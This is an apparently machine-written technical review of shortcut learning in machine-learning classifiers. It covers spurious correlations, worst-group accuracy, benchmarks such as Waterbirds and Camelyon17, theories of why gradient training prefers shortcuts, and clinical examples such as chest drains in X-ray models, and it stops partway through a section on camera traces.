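# Shortcut learning under distribution shift, and whether diverse ensembles can escape it

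## Shortcuts, distribution shift and how reliance on a shortcut is measured

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the thing it should recognise. The model answers correctly as long as the two occur together, but its accuracy drops sharply on data where they don't. This weakness often goes undetected in the tests the model passes during development. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language processing.

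The usual example of a shortcut comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues. Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using pictures from a single trip in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. An animal classifier, which goes by body shape, and a background classifier, which goes by the color of the ground (green for cow, beige for camel), would both score 100% on the training pictures and on any others from the same trip. They differ on a cow in the desert, which the background classifier labels a camel.

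Real systems do something close to this. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave an online image tagger photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, its top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow". They also measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on pictures from some camera locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly. So the scenery can't be the whole explanation, although a cropped picture still includes some of the ground and all of the local lighting.

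Some vocabulary makes the problem easier to state. The source distribution supplies the labelled training data, and the target distribution is the one on which the model has to work. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training one. The standard way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

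θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for the input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. The formula contains nothing about animals or grass. The core feature is body shape, which the task is about and which still predicts the label in the desert. The spurious feature, or shortcut, is the ground, which predicts the label at the source but not at the target.

A hypothesis is a function from pictures to labels. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models for the same task by averaging or voting, and each model is one hypothesis. A design that takes less compute gives one network several output layers, called heads, and each head counts as a hypothesis. Ensembles often outperform their individual members, but if every member classifies by background, the ensemble will still label a cow in the desert a camel. An ensemble can help against a shortcut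 only if at least one member does not rely on it.

Whether a feature is spurious depends as much on the task as on the data. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out that if the task is to sort bird photographs by habitat, the bird is the spurious feature and the scenery is the relevant one. They also distinguish between spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as cows spending more time on grass than on dunes, and those that come from how the data was collected, such as when one photographer, who signs every picture, happens to have taken all the pictures of cows. Fairer sampling removes only the second kind.

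*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten data sets with distribution shifts from real applications. It treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups, and distinguishes two kinds of shift. In domain generalisation, the target domains are new. For example, a model might be trained on some hospitals and tested on another. In subpopulation shift, the target domains all occur in the training data, and only their proportions change. A source with a few desert cows and a target with many would be a subpopulation shift. If the source has no desert cows, the case falls outside that definition and is much harder.

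### Incomplete and complete correlation

Suppose 5% of the cows stand on sand and 5% of the camels on grass. The correlation between ground and label is now incomplete. The background classifier gets these exceptions wrong and the animal classifier gets them right, so the animal classifier fits the labels better. Few examples are needed to show this, since the chance that 100 random pictures from this source include no exception is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Training may still not make good use of the exceptions.

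The correlation is complete when the shortcut gives the correct label for every training example. For every picture x that the source can produce, the animal classifier A and the background classifier B then agree, so A(x) = B(x), and both equal the label. Both classifiers have zero loss on any new pictures from the source, so a held-out validation set drawn from it cannot distinguish them. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between A and B is 1 for every observation, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Choosing between A and B requires something other than labelled source data.

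The design of a network may determine which rule it learns, as a toy experiment shows in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. Their training images showed stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A fully connected network of three layers learned position, and fell to random guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes around. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned that shortcut from the same data.

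Geirhos and colleagues argue against relying on larger data sets to prevent shortcut learning, because collections that grow by orders of magnitude keep their systematic biases. Data from several sources can do better. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with green pastures behind 80% of the cows in the first and 90% in the second. The link between cow and green varies and the link between cow and body shape does not, so a method that keeps only the stable link will ignore the background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests such a method on text, states that the strength of the spurious correlation has to vary across the training sets. If all the cows in both countries had green pastures behind them, the method would have no variation to use.

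So far the animal's shape has been enough to determine the label. When the correlation is incomplete and the core feature is noisy, the best possible predictor on the source may have to use the shortcut as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of skin-lesion photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects things that the doctor knew and the photograph may not show, so a model that ignored it would do worse on the source data. They call this a structural failure and contrast it with underspecification, where a model with the right structure would do just as well on the source as the wrong ones, but nothing in training favors it. Underspecification is clearest when the correlation is complete.

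### Near-optimal sets

Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible decision rules as nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also do well on new test data from the same distribution, and some of those still work when the distribution changes. A shortcut is a rule that does well on test data from the same distribution but fails when the distribution changes.

D'Amour and colleagues define the middle set more precisely and study which predictors training returns from it. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same held-out performance. To detect this, they repeat the training, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and compare the resulting models on inputs designed to probe them. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, models that were equivalent on ordinary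 test data behaved differently on these inputs.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turn the set into something that an algorithm can work with. Let F be all the functions that the network can express and L(f) the expected loss of f on the source distribution. The ε-optimal set contains every function whose source loss is at most ε:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

If the loss is the error rate, any two classifiers in this set disagree on at most a share 2ε of the source data (2% when ε is 0.01), because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. This limit does not apply to their disagreement on the target data. The background classifier stays in the set at ε = 0 only if the correlation is complete. If 5% of the source examples are exceptions, it is in the set only when ε is at least 0.05.

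F^ε is inconveniently large because a neural network can express endlessly many functions that fit the source, many of which differ only on inputs that will never occur in practice. Lee and colleagues therefore use an unlabelled data set D from the target and treat two functions as equal if they give the same label to every example in D. The resulting equivalence classes form the Dε-optimal set, which has at most 2ⁿ members when there are two labels and n unlabelled examples.

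In the cow example, suppose first that D holds only cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal and background classifiers agree on every picture and merge into a single class, so D cannot distinguish them. Now suppose D holds two pictures, a cow on sand and a camel on grass. There are four ways to label the pair, all compatible with perfect source accuracy. The animal classifier labels them cow and camel, and the background classifier labels them camel and cow. A third rule, which outputs "camel" only when the animal and the background both indicate a camel, labels both pictures cow. A fourth, which outputs "camel" when either does, labels both camel. Two unlabelled pictures have thus reduced an unmanageable set to four candidates, and the true label of the first picture would eliminate two of those.

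This is why some methods look for several hypotheses at once. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines one set of hypotheses that are optimal on the training data and another that are optimal on the target data. Shortcuts belong only to the first set. The desired hypothesis belongs to both, so a method that covers more of the first set is more likely to include it. These methods depend on D containing examples where the candidates' predictions differ. The share of such examples is called the mix rate.

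### Worst-group accuracy

When exceptions to a shortcut are rare, a classifier can rely on the shortcut and still have high average accuracy. To detect this, researchers divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and compute the accuracy in each. The lowest is the worst-group accuracy. For example, a hypothetical classifier that relies heavily on the background might score as follows on 1,000 test pictures, 5% of which are exceptions.

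| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 471 | 99% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The classifier averages 95% accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst group is only 4%. On a target distribution where the four groups are equally common, it would average 54%, barely better than random guessing.

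Worst-group accuracy can't measure reliance on a shortcut that nobody suspected, because someone has to name the spurious feature and record its value for every test picture. It is also noisy when groups are small. In the table, one more correctly classified desert cow would double it. Pictures within a group can also differ in ways that affect accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy as its main metric, but changes the mix of species inside the rarest group of a bird data set between training and test. Most of the existing methods in its comparison then lost a notable part of their worst-group accuracy.

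Worst-group accuracy is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. They describe two other kinds of stress test. A shifted evaluation measures average accuracy on a different distribution, such as pictures from another country. A contrastive evaluation alters one input at a time and tests whether the output changes, for example whether the label changes when the same cow is pasted onto sand.

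### The benchmarks

The Waterbirds dataset is a version of the cow-and-camel problem in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, which leaves 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would score 95.0% on the training set but misclassify every image in those two groups.

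Sagawa and colleagues' results for ordinary ERM show that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst group. A network trained until it fitted every training image averaged 97.3% on test data, with 60.0% in the worst group. One trained for a single pass through the data averaged 93.8%, with 6.7% in the worst group. The first network had also classified all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training, but fitting these exceptions did not teach it to classify birds reliably without their usual background.

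Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. For any model that uses the background, an unweighted average over the same images is much lower.

Lee and colleagues made the completely correlated version, Waterbirds-CC, by deleting the exceptions from the training data. The original validation images serve as the unlabelled target set. A model trained with ERM on this version had an average accuracy of 60.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, compared with 50% on both for random guessing.

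CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the rarest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The completely correlated CelebA-CC tasks use other pairs of attributes. In one, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the shortcut is lipstick. A score on CelebA-CC therefore does not show how much harder complete correlation makes the hair-colour task.

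In MultiNLI, a language benchmark, a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" for contradictions, so a model can predict contradiction from those words without comparing the sentences. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, entailments that contain a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

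In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle are perfectly correlated.

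Because the two features occupy separate halves of each image, Shah and colleagues could measure reliance directly. They replaced the digit in each test image with a random one, unrelated to the label, and left the vehicle unchanged, then did the reverse. Random digits reduced accuracy to 50%, while random vehicles changed neither the accuracy nor the model's raw outputs, so the model depended on the digit alone. They attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to settle on the simplest predictive feature. The method isolates reliance on each feature better than worst-group accuracy does, but it needs features that an experimenter can swap independently, which is seldom possible in ordinary photographs.

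The last two benchmarks have no single labelled shortcut. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories and four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. A model is trained on some styles and tested on another.

Camelyon17 is the closest of these benchmarks to a deployed system. It contains 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to detect tumour in the centre of each patch. In the version by Koh and colleagues, the training data come from three hospitals and the test data from a different one. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training and got 97% accuracy on the training hospitals, against 79% and 67% on the other two. Differences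 in how laboratories stain their slides are one likely cause. Because the shortcut is not labelled, researchers cannot compare groups and have to use accuracy at the new hospital as the measure. Low accuracy there does not identify which feature failed.

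## Why gradient training prefers the shortcut

Shah and colleagues trained networks on images of a digit stacked with a vehicle, and the networks classified by the digit alone. They could have used the vehicle instead, since GoogLeNet, one of the networks tested, reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles. When several functions fit the same labels, the one a network learns depends on how training reaches a low loss. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training favors the shortcut, and a linear classifier with two inputs is enough to introduce most of them.

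### A linear example

Let the first input, x₁, be the shortcut and the second, x₂, be the core feature. The training data are (4, 1), labelled +1, and (−4, −1), labelled −1. The sign of either input gives the label, so the two features are equally predictive, but the shortcut is four times as large. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts its sign. An example's margin m is its score times its label y. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct.

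The usual cross-entropy loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and a gradient step on it changes the weights in proportion to

y · x / (1 + e^m)

For both training points, y · x is (4, 1), so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (4, 1) as they grow. The shortcut has four times the weight of the core feature and is also four times as large, so it supplies 16/17 of the score. When the shortcut flips, as it does for a cow on sand, the input is (−4, 1) and the correct label is +1. Weights of (4, 1) then give a score of −16 + 1 = −15, so the prediction is wrong.

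Longer training does not help, because the factor 1/(1 + e^m) in the gradient shrinks as the margin m grows. The factor starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.006 by the time the weights reach (1.2, 0.3), where the margin is 5.1. The core feature contributes only 0.3 of that margin, so the shortcut has shrunk the gradient before the core feature could be learned. If the core feature were the only input, its weight would have to reach 5.1 before the factor fell this far.

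*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect in the case where one feature is more frequent than another. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally: one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two coupled features differ in strength and the loss is cross-entropy with a penalty on the size of the weights. The proof covers the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which the weights of very wide networks move so little in training that the output is nearly linear in them.

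The effect also appeared in an ordinary network with 500 hidden units. Pezeshki and colleagues shifted the points of a two-dimensional task slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network then used only one coordinate, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

Spectral decoupling is a remedy that penalizes large outputs, which keeps the gradient from fading. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%. On handwritten digits whose color usually matched the label in training but contradicted it in the test, it raised accuracy from 24% to 68%. The model trained this way had still learned the color, since it scored 9% on colored images with the digit erased, the same as the ordinary model. But it had also learned the digit's shape, which could now outweigh the color.

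The colored digits are weaker evidence for starvation than they look. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time and color about 85%. Any method that minimises source error should therefore use color, whether or not starvation occurs. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test distribution.

### Large margins

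Shortcut learning can also be explained by the solution that training converges to. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For the two training points above, that vector is (4, 1)/17, with length 0.24. Using only the shortcut requires the vector (0.25, 0), which is hardly longer, while using only the core feature requires (0, 1), which is four times as long. A feature with large values needs only a small weight to reach the margin, so training favors it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to this preference for short weight vectors.

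Their argument concerns tasks where the core feature determines the label perfectly and the shortcut does not. In these tasks, the best predictor on the source ignores the shortcut, so the reliance on it can't be blamed on the data. The linear example seems at first to count against this argument, because adding a single cow in a desert, the point (−4, 1) with label +1, changes the maximum-margin weights to (0, 1), and the classifier then ignores the background.

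Real pictures have other details, though, and a classifier can use them to memorise an exception. Suppose the exceptional picture has a smudge, recorded in a third input that is 4 for this picture and 0 for the rest. The maximum-margin weights are now (4, 5, 8)/21, which give all three training points a margin of 1. A new desert cow without the smudge is the point (−4, 1, 0), which scores −11/21, so the classifier gets it wrong.

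Puli and colleagues showed this at a larger scale by training a linear model on 1,000 examples. Each example had a core feature that always predicted the label correctly, a shortcut feature that was ten times as large and correct 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. Training accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy stayed below 40% on test data where the shortcut was correct only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. The model had used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong. It classified about 30% of new examples of this kind correctly, compared with about 90% of new examples where the shortcut was right.

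They also proved that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions are few, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. Weights fitted to the noise of the exceptions increase those examples' margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d, but change other examples' margins by only about √d. With enough noise inputs, small weights can therefore memorise the exceptions with little effect on the other margins. The result holds even for models with fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require an oversized model. It is also consistent with the Waterbirds network that learned every exception in training and still did badly on the worst group in the test.

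If unequal margins are the problem, making them equal should help. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that penalise overly large margins, including spectral decoupling. All four beat ordinary training in worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks, and the best raised it from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds. But this remedy works only if the training data include exceptions to the shortcut. If the data contain only the points (4, 1) and (−4, −1), every linear classifier already has equal margins, including one that uses only the shortcut.

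Margins can't be the whole cause either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with squared error, a loss that does not reward ever larger margins. Their data form clusters, large ones for examples that follow the shortcut and small ones for exceptions. If the cluster means are orthogonal, the weight on the direction of cluster k has magnitude

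π_k ‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its mean and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take means of length 1, a large cluster with 47.5% of the data and a small one with 2.5%. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the direction of the large cluster counts ten times as much. With a variance of 0.001 they are 1.00 and 0.96, and the imbalance almost vanishes. Scatter within the groups is thus enough to produce a shortcut. Lim and colleagues add that a very strong penalty on outputs only moves a cross-entropy model towards this squared-error solution.

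### Simplicity as a count of linear pieces

In the linear example, the two features differ only in size. A digit and a vehicle also differ in how complicated a boundary the classifier has to draw. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to achieve the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. In what they call a k-slab, the two classes alternate in k bands along a coordinate, and the boundary needs k − 1 pieces (four for a 5-slab).

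Another dataset had 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 of them 5-slabs. Any one coordinate was enough to predict the label perfectly. As with the digits and vehicles, randomising part of the input showed what the network relied on. Shuffling all 49 slabs across examples did not affect how well the network's outputs separated the classes, but shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the separation to chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used the one linear coordinate when the number of slabs rose to 249.

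The networks relied on the linear coordinate even though they had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed that coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. The preference for simpler features also appeared when no feature was linear. In data that combined one 5-slab with many 7-slabs, the networks relied on the 5-slab.

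Networks preferred the linear coordinate even when this lowered their accuracy on the source distribution. In another data set, Shah and colleagues placed 10% of the examples at random near the zero point of the linear coordinate, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels. The 7-slab coordinates could still predict all of them. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data and relied on the linear coordinate alone, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorised many of the examples whose labels the linear coordinate could not predict.

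Shah and colleagues also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer and data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly √d, and the slab weights barely move from their random starting values.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a much wider class of data. They assumed that the coordinates are independent given the label, and that exactly one coordinate can separate the classes with a single threshold and a sufficient gap. For the "rich" regime, where weights move far enough to learn new features, they proved that if training of an infinitely wide network converges, it converges to a function of that coordinate alone, however many others also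 predict the label. They proved a similar result for the NTK regime, which they call "lazy", but only for one special data set.

The simplicity and margin accounts appear to contradict each other because they use "margin" in two senses. Shah and colleagues measure the distance between the examples and the boundary in the input space. A boundary using all 50 coordinates would lie farther from the examples, so by this measure their networks gave up margin for simplicity. Puli and colleagues blame the pursuit of margin, but the margin that training maximises is the score relative to the size of the weights. A boundary with four pieces needs larger weights than a straight one, so the straight one can have the larger margin in this second sense even if it lies closer to the examples. Morwani and colleagues derive their simplicity result from a maximum-margin theorem that uses the second sense.

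Researchers still disagree about what simplicity explains. Puli and colleagues object that a preference for linear over nonlinear features does not explain a choice between two linear features, such as the one in the example above. They also object that results about early training do not explain why the network does not learn the better feature later.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Availability covers differences in both size and complexity. They generated data from two hidden features and varied predictivity and availability separately, changing availability by, for instance, multiplying one feature by a constant or passing it through extra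 nonlinear layers. They defined bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough advantage in availability, they relied more on a shortcut even though it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units. Hermann and colleagues found the same bias using pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. A ResNet-18, a common image network, relied on the larger shape even when its color was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its color made networks better at classifying birds shown in the wrong setting.

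Their theory predicts that in a wide two-layer ReLU network, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence. The factor a is the feature's availability, and μ is the distance of each class mean from the boundary in standard deviations, which determines predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature should dominate once it is about 24% more available. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference shows up only in a ninth derivative, so the formula predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

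Hermann and colleagues also find that linear models are nearly unbiased, while the linear classifier with two inputs failed purely because of scale. The results differ because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so there is one best set of finite weights, and multiplying an input by four divides its weight by four. When the classes are separable, as in the two-input example, larger weights always reduce the loss further, and the scale of the inputs determines the direction in which the weights grow.

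Availability is harder to measure in photographs. In the NTK regime, a network learns some patterns of labels faster than others, and Lim and colleagues score a feature by how closely it matches the fast ones. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labelling that a ResNet-18 learned scored higher than the true labelling. However, they had to identify the learned labelling by hand from the trained network's predictions, so no one can yet use the score to predict a shortcut in advance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

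### How exceptions and more data change the outcome

Puli and colleagues' models could memorise exceptions because they trained on the same 1,000 examples many times. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) rules out memorisation by using fresh examples at every training step. In its data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule that no linear classifier can express. A third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

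Both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start and soon determines every prediction. Most examples then have a large margin, which slows the shortcut's growth and also suppresses the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if λ is small enough, accuracy on the exceptions tends to zero as the number of inputs grows, even though the same amount of data would be enough to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

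The outcome changes when there are more exceptions. In simulations with 100 inputs, the weight on the shortcut overshot and then shrank, and some units began to learn the core feature after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified the exceptions correctly too, but it kept the shortcut in a separate set of units.

In a simplified model of a single unit, the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. The rate is 0.40 when λ is 10%, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. When λ is zero, the correlation is complete and the core feature never catches up. This partly answers Puli and colleagues' question about later learning. A network may learn the core feature late in training if there are exceptions it can't memorise, but this can take a very long time when exceptions are rare.

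*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that follow it contribute almost no gradient. Without exceptions to the shortcut, this leaves little gradient for learning the core feature. But when the training data includes exceptions, they supply most of the remaining gradient and push the network toward the core feature, which can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias in sufficiently capable models.

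In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion by treating learning as compression. They score a hypothesis by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to record the labels it leaves uncertain. A more complex feature gives a lower total only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. Suppose 5% of the cows and camels are on the wrong ground. The background rule then leaves about 0.29 bits per picture to record, and the animal rule leaves none. If the animal rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its total becomes the lower one at about 35,000 pictures. If the correlation between animal and background is complete, the animal rule saves nothing on the labels, so the background rule has the lower total at any sample size. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues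 found that neural networks moved from one feature to the next in the order that optimal compression predicts.

### When the bias helps

The same tendency may be why neural networks generalize to new examples. They can fit random labels, so something other than the training data has to steer them towards functions that generalize, and many researchers think a preference for simple functions does this. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) add that the more complex a task is, the more likely the data is to contain a spurious pattern simpler than the task itself. Pezeshki and colleagues say that gradient starvation can protect against overfitting when training and test data share a dominant feature, because the network then loses little by ignoring weaker ones.

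Which optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, is safer depends on whether the dominant feature is the right one. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a widely used alternative, on digits with a small colored patch in one corner. When the patch changed color in the test, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) varied the strength of a spurious pixel. While the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and SGD did better than Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better.

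The preference for shortcuts may not depend on gradients. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which optimizers that use no gradients also favored simple solutions. The proposed reason is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any search is likely to find one. The paper's own experiments used texture images, and the networks learned from a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

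### Pretraining and scale

Most networks in use today start from weights already trained on a large general data set. This changes which features are easy to learn, because a rule's simplicity depends on the input that the new layers receive. If a pretrained network already represents body shape along a single direction, a rule based on body shape is linear for the layers on top of it. In terms of compression, the animal rule might then take only 100 extra bits to describe, and 350 pictures would be enough to make it the better choice.

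New layers trained on top of a pretrained network may not use all the useful features it provides. Morwani and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small network on its 2,048 output features. The small network's accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.9%. They then combined the features of pairs of images, taking the components along three directions in feature space from one image and everything else from the other. The network's predictions matched the label of the image that supplied the three directions 91.5% of the time. Yet a second network, trained with those directions removed, still reached high accuracy, so the first had left much useful information unused. The experiment does not show whether the three directions represented the bird or the background.

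Hermann and colleagues also found that the size and color of the background influenced models pretrained on ImageNet, and Lim and colleagues' ResNet-18 was pretrained too. None of these experiments varied the amount of pretraining, so they don't show how much more of it would help. The evidence on model size is mixed. Depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' small networks, while *When Data Imbalance Helps* credits the more capable models with overcoming it.

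A network may also represent a feature that its answers do not depend on. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of weights trained on the stacked digits and vehicles. Some responded to the vehicle, although Shah and colleagues had found no effect of it on the output. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer. The early layers contributed to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the late layers mostly by losing the core feature. Each layer's contribution varied with the data set and the architecture, so retraining only the last layer may recover the core feature in one network but not in another.

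## Shortcuts found in deployed and recent models

Researchers built the shortcuts into Waterbirds and the stacked digit-and-vehicle images. In data collected for practical use, researchers have to find a shortcut before they can measure how much a model relies on it, and every search method misses some kinds.

### A chest drain that gives away a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The drain is a sign that a doctor has already diagnosed the condition, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut.

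Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this shortcut through an error audit. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a neural network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so that the team could measure the network's AUC for each group. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it.

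The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the cases had drains. Patients with drains are already receiving treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

The drain may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups contain different patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the X-rays with drains to also have more accurate labels. Isolating the drain's effect would require erasing it from an image and running the network again.

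Doctors can decide in advance which subgroups to compare, but they will leave out any they haven't thought of. An error audit can find unexpected subgroups, though the auditor may overlook a rare one. Software can also cluster the cases by the network's internal features. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this, 17% of the cases in a cluster with many errors had chest drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors, so comparing the clusters would have drawn attention to the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same procedure barely separated the known subgroups.

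*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, which may be the variation that clustering needs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the patient data that developers have, so hospital records may not reveal them either.

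### Traces of the camera

The camera, its settings and later processing leave traces in a photograph that people rarely notice. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these traces in 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They included CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions.

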